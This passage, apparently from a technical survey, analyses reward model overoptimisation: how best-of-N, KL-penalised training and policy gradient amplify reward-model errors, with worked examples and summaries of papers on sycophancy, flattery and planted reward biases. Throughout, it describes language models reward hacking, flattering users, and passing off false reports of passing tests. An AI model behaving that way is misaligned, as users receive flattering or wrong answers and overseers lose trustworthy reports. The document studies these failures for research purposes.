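A drawn answer wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score lower, which has probability $U^{N-1}$, and any of the $N$ draws could be the winner. The formula depends only on ranks, so doubling the gap between two scores doesn't affect best-of-N, although it does change the result of KL-penalised training.

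To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues sorted the prompts from their reward-gap measurement by whether agreeing or correcting answers had scored higher on average. They then ran best-of-N with a model that had not written any of those answers. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often where correction had. A version of the model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, was also more sycophantic than before that training. The test shows that the reward gap predicts the direction of change. It doesn't show that the gap measures human bias correctly, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the answers, and reward models' errors include anything training added as well as human bias. The results are averages over many prompts, so they could hide a minority where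 the direction reversed.

The theorems differ in how closely they describe real planners. PPO only approximates the solution in Theorem 1, and Shapira and colleagues expect it to come close only near convergence and with a flexible enough model. Theorem 3 describes best-of-N as developers run it, including its failure to find the highest-scoring possible answer.

### Low average error, high regret

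Developers usually judge a reward model by its average accuracy on held-out comparisons, but this can guarantee little about the resulting policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) studies "error-regret mismatch", in which a reward model has low error on its data distribution but produces a policy with large regret, measured in true reward.

Suppose the developer tolerates an average error of ε and a regret of L. A data distribution is "safe" if every reward model within that error leads to a policy within that regret, and unsafe otherwise. According to Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper, any distribution that covers every possible action is safe for a small enough ε. But the permitted ε depends on the smallest probability the data give to any action, which is tiny in a realistic problem. If some style of answer appears once in a million training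 examples, misjudging it by a full point changes the average error by a millionth of a point.

The negative result follows from the same arithmetic. If the data cover a bad policy's behaviour rarely enough, a reward model that is right everywhere else can give that behaviour the highest score and still have an average error below a fixed ε. The summary gives the example of a harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space. A chatbot's training data would hardly ever contain one, so a reward model could score it highly with almost no loss of accuracy. If there are enough separate ways to behave badly, no data distribution is safe, because none can cover them all well enough. A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem if, for every prompt, the starting policy gives some bad answer a low enough probability.

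These are worst-case results about reward models that could exist. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and leaves open how many observed failures have this cause. The theorems also cover error from any source. Human bias is often easier to find in the data, because raters who like flattery reward it in common answers.

The results also assume a planner that finds the optimum, but best-of-N chooses from only N draws, so it can't raise any answer's probability more than N-fold. The average overrating of the answers it selects is therefore at most N times the average size of the reward model's error under the starting policy. If that average error is 0.001, sixteen draws can't produce an average overrating above 0.016, while a thousand draws could produce one of a full point. Misjudged answers that are too rare to appear in the training data are also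 unlikely to appear in a small number of draws.

Good answers can also be too rare for the planner to find. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure this with a coverage coefficient $C$, the average of $\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)$ over the answers of a good comparison policy $\pi^*$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. If the comparison policy always gives one answer, and the starting policy gives it 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. They prove that for any way of selecting answers, there are cases where the loss is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error under the starting policy. If $C$ is 100 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, this lower bound is 0.25. They also show that best-of-N performs worse once N passes a threshold.

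### Example A: a rare flaw that scores highest

Two small examples, with numbers chosen for illustration, show how the same planner can either hide a bias or make it worse.

In example A, 1% of the starting policy's answers have a flaw that raters love, perhaps a fabricated but very convincing source. Their true value is −2, but they always get the highest scores. The other 99% vary in quality according to a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them correctly. Best-of-N avoids the flaw only if none of its N draws has it, which has probability $0.99^N$. The average true reward is therefore

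$$0.99^N\, m_N - 2\,(1 - 0.99^N),$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws: about 1.03, 1.77, 2.34 and 2.83 for N of 4, 16, 64 and 256.

| Draws (N) | Flawed answer returned | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.91 |
| 16 | 15% | 1.21 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.28 |
| 256 | 92% | −1.63 |
| Exact planner | 100% | −2 |

True reward peaks at about 13 draws and returns to its starting value by about 80. An exact planner returns a flawed answer every time, and limited search avoids most of that effect. With more than one draw, limited search still amplifies the bias relative to the starting policy, but for the first dozen draws the gain from choosing better ordinary answers exceeds the loss from choosing flawed ones.

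In this small example of error-regret mismatch, the reward model ranks about 98% of random pairs of answers correctly, yet the answer it scores highest is far worse than the starting policy's average answer.

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a similar example for KL-penalised training, also with invented numbers. Two answers each have a starting probability of 49%, and users find them acceptable with probability 0.9 and 0.6. A third answer has the remaining 2% and is acceptable with probability 0.4, but a spurious feature raises its reward to 0.64, just above the best answer's 0.62. The average probability of an acceptable answer starts at 0.743, rises to about 0.86 when β is 20, falls to about 0.55 when β is 200, and approaches 0.4 as β grows without limit.

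### Example B: common flattery and rare excellence

In example B, the starting policy gives a plain answer 80% of the time, a flattering answer 19% of the time, and an excellent answer 1% of the time. Plain answers have a true value of 0 and a proxy score of 0. Flattering answers have a true value of −0.5 but a proxy score of 1. Excellent answers have a true value of 3, and the reward model also scores them 3.

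Best-of-N returns an excellent answer if it draws at least one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. It returns flattery if it draws at least one flattering answer and no excellent ones, which happens with probability $0.99^N - 0.80^N$. The ideal policy always gives an excellent answer. The reward model values that policy correctly and ranks it highest, so the loss consists only of planner error and overrating. Figures are rounded.

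| Draws (N) | Flattering | Excellent | Planner error | Overrating | Lost true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 1% | 2.78 | 0.29 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 55% | 4% | 2.33 | 0.83 | 3.16 |
| 16 | 82% | 15% | 1.73 | 1.23 | 2.97 |
| 64 | 53% | 47% | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.84 |
| 256 | 8% | 92% | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Exact planner | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going from one draw to four cuts planner error by 0.45 but raises the overrating by 0.54, so the outcome gets slightly worse. Flattery peaks at 82% with about 15 draws and returns to its starting rate of 19% only after about 165 draws. In this example, limited search is the most biased option by either baseline, and searching more corrects the bias.

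Average accuracy is misleading here too, but in the opposite direction. An exact planner would still lose nothing, even though the reward model correctly ranks only 6% of pairs of answers of different kinds. Accuracy is this low because nearly all such pairs compare a flattering answer with a plain one.

Example B also shows how much the choice of planner matters. Under exact KL-penalised training with the same scores, flattery never exceeds 35%. It peaks with β at about 1.2, when the average proxy reward reaches flattery's own score of 1, and drops below its starting rate once β passes about 2.1. Shapira and colleagues construct a reversal of the same form. KL-penalised training does better than best-of-N here because it responds to the size of the scores, and 3 is well above 1. If the reward model gave excellent answers 1.1 instead, best-of-N would behave exactly as before, while flattery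 under KL-penalised training would peak at about 90%. (The best-of-N figures come from direct counting. The proof of Theorem 3 assumes that no two answers tie, and with only three distinct scores its formula would put flattery at 47% for four draws, when the true figure is 55%.)

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) name both patterns in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. Example A is "reward hacking", in which true reward rises and then falls as N grows. Example B is "reward grokking", in which true reward falls and then rises. In Example B, the low point is at five draws. The other possibilities they list are steady improvement and immediate decline. They state in Theorem 1 that true reward under best-of-N has at most one turning point.

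That claim is too broad when stated for any bounded true reward. Suppose example A also had one superb answer in 100,000 that outscored even the flawed ones. True reward would rise until about 13 draws, then fall below its starting level, and recover after several hundred thousand draws. For best-of-N, one turning point is guaranteed if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, as in both examples. Otherwise, a decline at moderate N doesn't show what happens at much larger N.

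### How rare each behaviour is

The examples differ in which behaviour has the highest proxy score and how often the starting policy produces the other behaviours. A behaviour with starting probability $p$ has a 63% chance of turning up at least once in about $1/p$ draws. In example A, the biased behaviour has the highest score but needs about 100 draws to become likely, so a planner that takes far fewer draws mostly misses it. In example B, flattery becomes likely after about five draws and excellence only after about 100, so a planner that takes between five and 100 draws mostly finds flattery.

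The results are sensitive to these frequencies. If excellent answers in example B were ten times as common, replacing plain ones, the chance of selecting flattery would peak at only 41%, with five draws. If excellent answers were a tenth as common, that chance would peak at 97%, with about 25 draws, and flattery would still be the more likely result after 600 draws. If the flaw in example A were a tenth as common, the average true reward at 256 draws would be about 1.7 instead of −1.6.

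Limited search hides a bias when the reward model scores the biased behaviour highest but the starting policy seldom produces it. Limited search makes the bias worse than exact search would when the biased behaviour is common and a better behaviour, which the reward model scores even higher, is rare. If the biased behaviour is both common and scored highest, as in the original sky example, limited search hides little of the bias after the first few draws.

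Rarity has a different effect when the policy is trained by gradient steps, because a rare answer can gain probability slowly even if it scores highly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, which adjusts a model to raise its average proxy reward. In the simplest version of the paper's setting, the push to make an answer more likely is its current probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the current average. At the start of example B, the average proxy reward is 0.22. Treating each kind of answer as a single output, the push on flattery is $0.19 \times 0.78 = 0.15$ and the push on excellence is $0.01 \times 2.78 = 0.03$. Flattery therefore gains about five times as fast as excellence, despite its much lower score.

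In a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, common, mediocre answers can provably hold up policy-gradient training for an arbitrarily long time. Some errors in a reward model can therefore help, because scoring a common mediocre answer too low can steer the policy past it. In the same model, errors on sufficiently improbable answers provably have little effect on the result, even though the gradient takes every answer into account. But the cutoff for "sufficiently improbable" becomes exponentially stricter as training goes on, so an error that is harmless in a short run may not be harmless in a long one.

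To use any of this, a developer would need to know roughly how often the starting policy produces each behaviour. That is hardest to measure in the cases that matter most, where the behaviour is rare. The developer would have to sample about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

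## Choosing the best of many samples

Best-of-N draws N answers and always picks the one that scores highest, so its planner error comes only from answers it never drew. Because N is the only limit on the search, researchers can raise it to reduce planner error gradually and measure how true reward changes.

### How far N draws can move the policy

If no two answers tie and none is likely to come up twice, the KL divergence between best-of-N and the starting policy is

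$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

To see why, give every answer a percentile $u$, the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, while the highest of N draws has probability density $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence between these two densities is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \log N + (N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log u \, du,$$

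and the last integral equals $-1/N$.

| Draws (N) | KL divergence | Square root of KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 |

Each doubling of N adds less than 0.7 to the divergence, so best-of-N is an expensive way to move far from the starting policy.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence, though many papers have treated it as exact in all cases. It is close to exact for long answers, since any particular wording is very unlikely, but it can be far off when there are few possible outputs. With two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large N becomes. The sky example also has only two answers,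 and its divergence for best-of-8 was 0.92, where the formula gives 1.20. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to a wider class of models, including those with continuous outputs.

### The founding experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true reward with human raters would have taken too many labels, so they used a large "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. It had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on training language models with human feedback. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward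 models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by proxy reward and scored them with the gold model.

As N grew, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward over the starting policy fitted

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly it wears off. The researchers settled on this formula using data with N up to 1,000. They then tested it with N up to 60,000, and it still predicted the gold reward well.

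Under the formula, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where it equals $\alpha^2/4\beta$. It returns to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For illustration, if α is 0.8 and β is 0.2, the gain peaks at 0.80 with about 150 draws, then falls to 0.76 with 1,000 draws, 0.53 with 60,000, and zero with about 24 million. The decline is slow because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of N.

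Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gains diminished more slowly. Proxies of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

The reward's error in this experiment was simulated. Every label agreed with the gold model, so the only error was whatever the proxies failed to learn. Gao and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of their work, because it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. The gold model may well have inherited biases from the people who rated answers for InstructGPT, but the experiment treats its scores as the truth, so a proxy that copied those biases perfectly would show no overoptimisation.

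### Why random noise alone does not cause the fall

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One version, "regressional Goodhart", is selection on noise. Suppose the proxy reward is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the gold reward and $Z$ is independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward $\hat x$ is

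$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If $X$ and $Z$ each have a variance of 1, half of any average gain in proxy reward is also a gain in gold reward. Best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 2.50 and the gold reward by 1.25, while best-of-256 raises them by 4.00 and 2.00. The gap between the two gains grows with more samples, but the gold reward still rises. This kind of noise reduces the benefit of selection but never makes further selection harmful.

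Gao and colleagues conclude that their noise must have had some other distribution, or that something besides noise caused the fall. They mainly blame "extremal Goodhart", in which selection picks answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

A bias that all raters share can behave like noise in this calculation. Suppose raters like lists, and the amount of list formatting varies between answers independently of their quality. If the raters' bonus for lists replaces $Z$, the formula is unchanged. Selection partly favors answers with more lists, but the expected true reward keeps rising with N. Unlike noise, this error would not shrink with more labels.

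If the feature that raters like usually comes with lower quality, selection may do harm from the second draw onwards. But when everything is normally distributed, the expected true reward is a straight-line function of the proxy reward, so it can't rise and then fall. It can do so only if the relationship changes among the highest-scoring answers. This happened in example A, where the reward model scored ordinary answers correctly but scored answers with one rare flaw above them all. The highest-scoring answers affect the expected true reward more as N grows, as the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues also implies.

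### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. For $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}.$$

Their theory uses a simplified model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the answers relevant. They prove that no policy can gain more than $\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$ standard deviations of gold reward. The proof limits the gain in two separate ways.

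The KL budget sets the first limit. A starting policy that has no information about the rewards earns the average reward. A policy within KL divergence $K$ of it can gain at most $K/t + t/2$ for any positive $t$, by a standard inequality, and the best choice of $t$ gives a limit of $\sqrt{2K}$. This limit is quite tight. With a perfect scorer and normally distributed rewards, best-of-256 has a divergence of 4.55 and gains 2.83 standard deviations, compared with a limit of 3.02.

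The second limit comes from the data. $M$ comparisons contain at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt, and the policy has no information about any other answer. At best, it picks the highest of the relevant answers in the data. The expected maximum of $n$ standard normal draws is at most $\sqrt{2\log n}$, which leads to the term in $\log M$.

Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can get close to these limits by picking about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and comparing every pair, which yields a complete ranking. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the result, because each answer is compared with many others and its share of wins ends up close to the right value.

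More data therefore helps, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 1.4. The result also suggests that the KL budget should grow in proportion to $\log M$. Since the divergence of best-of-N is about $\log N - 1$, the useful number of draws grows roughly as a power of the number of comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, tried values of N up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. In the runs without label noise, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation for the smallest proxy, 98.9% for the middle one and 97.2% for the largest. Curves in $M$ and $\sqrt M$ fitted much worse (57.1% and 80.3% for the smallest proxy).

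For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 99.0%, so the square-root form is less certain than the slow growth. The amount of data also rose with the variety of prompts, because each prompt contributed 300 comparisons. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000.

In a second set of runs, the researchers added random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels. The basic pattern held, although the fit dropped to about 95 or 96%, and for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted slightly better than its square root.

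Every label in these experiments came from the gold model, either exactly or with random errors, and the researchers leave human preferences to future work. The law therefore doesn't cover a bias that all raters share, such as a bonus for agreement. With more comparisons, the proxy would only learn that bias more precisely. In the simplified world, the upper limit on the gain in true reward would still hold, but nothing would guarantee that a policy could get near it. A developer who raised the KL budget in step with $\log M$ might just be selecting more accurately for agreement.

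### Selection with scorers trained on human labels

Experiments on reward models trained with human labels show that selection passes on their biases. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited the final layer of such a model to make its scores depend less on features such as length, confidence and sycophancy. With the edited scores, best-of-N chose answers with less needless wordiness and sycophancy, and a separate language model rated their overall quality about the same. The planner had not changed, so the original scores must have caused some of the wordiness and sycophancy.

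It is unclear how much of that was human bias. Liu and colleagues also built a test set from human votes in which style works against the answer voters preferred. The original reward model's choices matched the voters' 20% of the time, and the edited model's matched 56% of the time. This suggests that the original model gave style more weight than the voters did.

Selection can also fail when the human labels are nearly all correct. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that sample many action sequences and favour those a learned scorer rates highly; at its hardest setting, this search becomes best-of-N. One author labelled 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, without knowing which clip was better. Leaving out ties, the labels matched the true ranking 97.6% of the time. Yet under hard search with the resulting scorer, the drawer stayed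 shut in all 20 runs, although the policy that supplied the starting actions opened it every time. The search failed mainly because the scorer was trained on too few examples to judge the unusual actions that the search proposed, not because the labels were biased.

### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N is one way to draw many answers without fully trusting the highest score. It draws N answers and picks answer $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i}$, where $r_i$ is the answer's proxy reward. When λ is 0, the choice is random, which reproduces the starting policy. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

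Khalaf and colleagues show how to choose λ. As λ increases, expected true reward stops improving when true reward no longer correlates with proxy reward among answers weighted by soft selection. At lower values of λ, answers with higher proxy reward are still better on average. Their HedgeTune procedure finds the λ where improvement stops numerically, using a sample of answers with both true and proxy rewards.

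One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy reward that was wrong only for the top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy reward meant a lower true reward. When the top 5% were wrong, tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from around 50 draws onwards. Other tests used small proxies trained on labels from a gold reward model, in some runs with 25% label noise. In these tests, tuned soft selection reached the peak reward without the later decline. When a proxy was misleading throughout, the best λ was 0.

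*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors. A model controlling a simulated robot arm proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a physics simulator with deliberate faults scored them. In some runs, the fault was random noise in the predicted positions of objects. In others, the simulated arm responded too strongly or too weakly to commands, which is a systematic error but not a human one.

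Across 60 tasks and all three faults, increasing the number of draws from one to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. With an accurate scorer, the rate rose to 49.8%, so the faults removed about half the gain but did not reverse it. Some groups of tasks did get worse. In one group, which the researchers selected because it showed this decline, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 draws to 70% with 75.

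With 75 draws, soft selection helped most against the systematic errors. It raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak, and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. With random noise, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. These figures use the best of the few settings tried, and no single setting was best for every fault.

Khattar and colleagues also examined choices that broke a safety rule even though the scorer predicted they were safe. In one set of decisions with noisy positions, their number rose from 95 with five draws to 161 with 75 draws. A filter that relies on the scorer's own predictions can't catch these choices.

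Tuning has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the developer can measure true reward on a sample of answers. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a stronger reward model or a language model as the judge. But if the judge shares the raters' bias, tuning won't reveal it. In the sky example, a judge that favours agreement, as the annotators do, would lead the developer to choose the largest possible λ. Bakshi and Bose's remedy uses 100 ranked pairs of proposals to set the strength of the search. It was the safest fix they tested, but they say that it also can't detect a bias that the scorer shares with the person ranking the pairs.

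### Limits based on coverage

Huang and colleagues need less information about the error. They assume only that the developer knows the size of ε, the root-mean-square error of the reward model on the starting policy's answers. They also use the coverage coefficient $C$ introduced earlier, which is large when the starting policy rarely produces good answers. For rewards between 0 and 1, and once N is large enough relative to $C$, they prove that the true reward lost by best-of-N is at most a constant times

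$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}.$$

As N grows, the first term falls because good answers become more likely to turn up, and the second rises because overrated answers do too. If $C$ is 10 and ε is 0.01, the sum is smallest at about 440 draws, where it equals 0.31 (leaving out the constant). The best any method can guarantee in the same situation is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, or 0.03. Best-of-N falls short of this because raising N to find good answers also increases the exposure to errors.

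Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold and gives no weight to answers below it. A separate setting caps how much more likely any answer can become, no matter how many answers the developer draws, which limits how much a rare, badly overrated answer can gain. With the right setting, the method matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant, and drawing more answers doesn't weaken that guarantee. The right setting depends on $C$ and ε, which developers seldom know.

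The researchers tested the new method on mathematics and science questions, where true reward meant a correct final answer. One test set was GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. With the weakest of four reward models and 8,192 samples, best-of-N lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N did slightly better, gaining 13.1% against 12.4% for the new method. Over twelve combinations of task and reward model, all with the same starting policy, the new method had the higher average in eight, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

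The guarantee covers human bias as well as other errors, since it depends only on the size of the error. But it is useful only if the average error is small, and a common bias makes that error large. In the sky example, the reward model overrates agreement by 1.5 points, and 20% of the starting policy's answers agree, so ε is 0.67. The best possible guarantee then limits the loss to about 0.75 points, again leaving out the constant, while always agreeing loses only one point.

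### Penalising unfamiliar answers

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) adjust the scores used to choose among samples. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts less accurately on unusual answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Their method, "caution", subtracts a multiple of that error from the proxy reward and then applies best-of-N as usual. Like some uses of reward model ensembles, it lowers scores where the reward model seems unreliable.

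They trained the network only on GSM8K and also tested it on two harder sets of problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BBH-Hard, best N | BBH-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
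| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Caution removed most of the decline on GSM8K and about half of it on BBH-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. On both harder sets, though, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked best. The reward model's scores made selection worse overall on those sets, and caution only reduced the harm.

On one problem, a long, wrong solution that ignored the required format ranked first out of 1,000 answers by proxy reward, but 996th once caution was added. On another, a short, correct solution rose from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from favouring answers in the expected format, which an automatic checker can mark as correct.

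Yu and colleagues assume that the reward model is reliable on typical answers and makes its serious mistakes on unusual ones. This assumption fits errors like the one in example A, where the overrated flaw is rare. It doesn't fit a bias toward flattery if a fifth of the starting policy's answers flatter the user, because those answers are familiar and would receive little penalty. In example B, penalizing unfamiliar answers could even make the bias worse, because the excellent answers make up only 1% of the total and are the most likely to look unfamiliar.

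## Training by small local updates

Reinforcement learning changes the model a little at a time until it tends to produce high-scoring answers on the first draw, whereas best-of-N leaves the model unchanged and discards low-scoring answers. With reinforcement learning, planner error depends on where training started and when it stopped, as well as on how many answers the model sampled.

### One update, and then many

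Most developers use some form of policy gradient. The model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the average score from each answer's score to get its "advantage". The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage slightly more likely and those with a negative advantage slightly less likely. The next step uses new answers from the updated model. Three common versions, PPO, GRPO and RLOO, differ mainly in how they estimate the average and how much they let one step change the model.

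In the simplest model of this process, each answer $y$ has its own adjustable number $\theta_y$, called a logit, and its probability $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $e^{\theta_y}$. On average, training changes the logit at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big[r(y) - \hat V(\pi)\big],$$

where $\hat V(\pi)$ is the policy's current average proxy reward. The factor $\pi(y)$ appears because training mostly reinforces what the model already produces.

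In example B, this initially pushes the model toward flattery about five times as strongly as toward excellence. If we follow the equation further and treat each kind of answer as a single output, flattery passes 50% after about 3.4 units of training time and peaks at about 96%. Excellent answers stay between 1% and 2% for most of that period and overtake flattery only after about 55 units. Average true reward meanwhile falls from −0.07 to about −0.44. With the same scores, flattery peaked at 82% under best-of-N and at 35% under exact KL-penalised training, so gradient training is the most biased of the three planners here unless it runs for a very long time.

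Training also favours the more common of two behaviours that earn the same reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) analyses a model that mixes several fixed policies and learns only their weights. Among policies that tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger starting weight gains weight faster. For instance, if raters can't tell an honest report of passing tests from a false one, the two earn the same score, and training favours whichever the model initially wrote more often.

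Real training estimates the update from a few samples, which puts rare answers at a further disadvantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when GRPO draws $K$ answers to a prompt, correct solutions with a probability far below $1/K$ usually go unsampled and lose probability as the sampled correct ones gain it. With eight draws, an answer with a 1% probability appears only about 8% of the time.

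A related problem is that standard updates spend too much effort on prompts the model already handles well. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) addresses this by giving more weight to answers that are both surprising and better than average, and less to answers that are surprising and worse. The method learned faster than PPO on image, sequence and control tasks. But it uses the reward to judge which answers are better, so it would presumably give a rare answer that raters overrate the same extra weight as a rare good one.

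A language model's answers share parameters rather than each having a separate logit, so an update that makes one answer more likely also affects the probabilities of similar answers. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre answer delays training even more if its features point away from those of the best answer, and that the policy may then never reach the best answer. If the two answers are similar, the mediocre one need not hinder training.

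They found the same kind of trap when training a 1.7-billion-parameter model to follow two formatting instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success could teach it both. In some other cases, half credit worked better. The half credit was a design choice and involved no raters, but a bias that gives flattery a middling score should have much the same effect. Weak optimisation favours the error here, because more training, or a lower score for the mediocre answer, would lead to something better.

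### When the scores barely differ

Training can also be slow because the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers the policy usually produces. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across the policy's answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. The result holds for both true and proxy reward, however accurately the reward model ranks answers. A reward model can rank answers correctly with only small gaps between their scores, and small gaps lead to small updates.

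To test this, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against several reward models, using another reward model as the stand-in for true reward. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but had compressed scores, with a variance of 0.11. It raised true reward much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59 to 66% of the policy's answer pairs correctly but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. During the first couple of passes through the data, some of these less accurate models raised true reward more than training on the stand-in itself did. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

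The less accurate models' advantage was temporary. In longer runs, their true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Compressed scores don't affect best-of-N in this way, because it uses only their order, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

The errors in these reward models came from learning on simulated labels, but the same arithmetic applies to human bias. In the sky example, careful judges scored correction one point higher than agreement. If raters favored agreement by one point, the two answers would tie and training wouldn't move. If they favored it by three points, agreement would lead by two, and training would start moving toward it twice as fast as unbiased scores would have moved toward correction. A short run won't reveal the bias when the gap between the biased scores is small, but a large gap speeds up training toward the wrong answer, so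 fast progress isn't evidence that the reward is right.

Shang and colleagues used this kind of analysis to improve the usual accuracy score for reward models. Their version ignores a misranking if all the worse answers score below the policy's current average, since training would make those answers less likely anyway. Across 13 reward models and four language models, it usually predicted the gain in true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

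### Following a planted bias through training

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a known bias in the reward so that they could see when a policy discovered it. A language model judged each answer for quality, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer showed a chosen habit, such as praising itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on instruction-following prompts (VerInstruct) or medical ones (HealthBench). The bias was simulated, with no human raters involved, although people might well share some of these preferences.

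They estimated when the habit began from the growing gap between scores with and without the bonus, and from the habit's spread among high-scoring answers. They also used the first 60 steps to calculate an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the habit is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

| Planted preference | Training prompts | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
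| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
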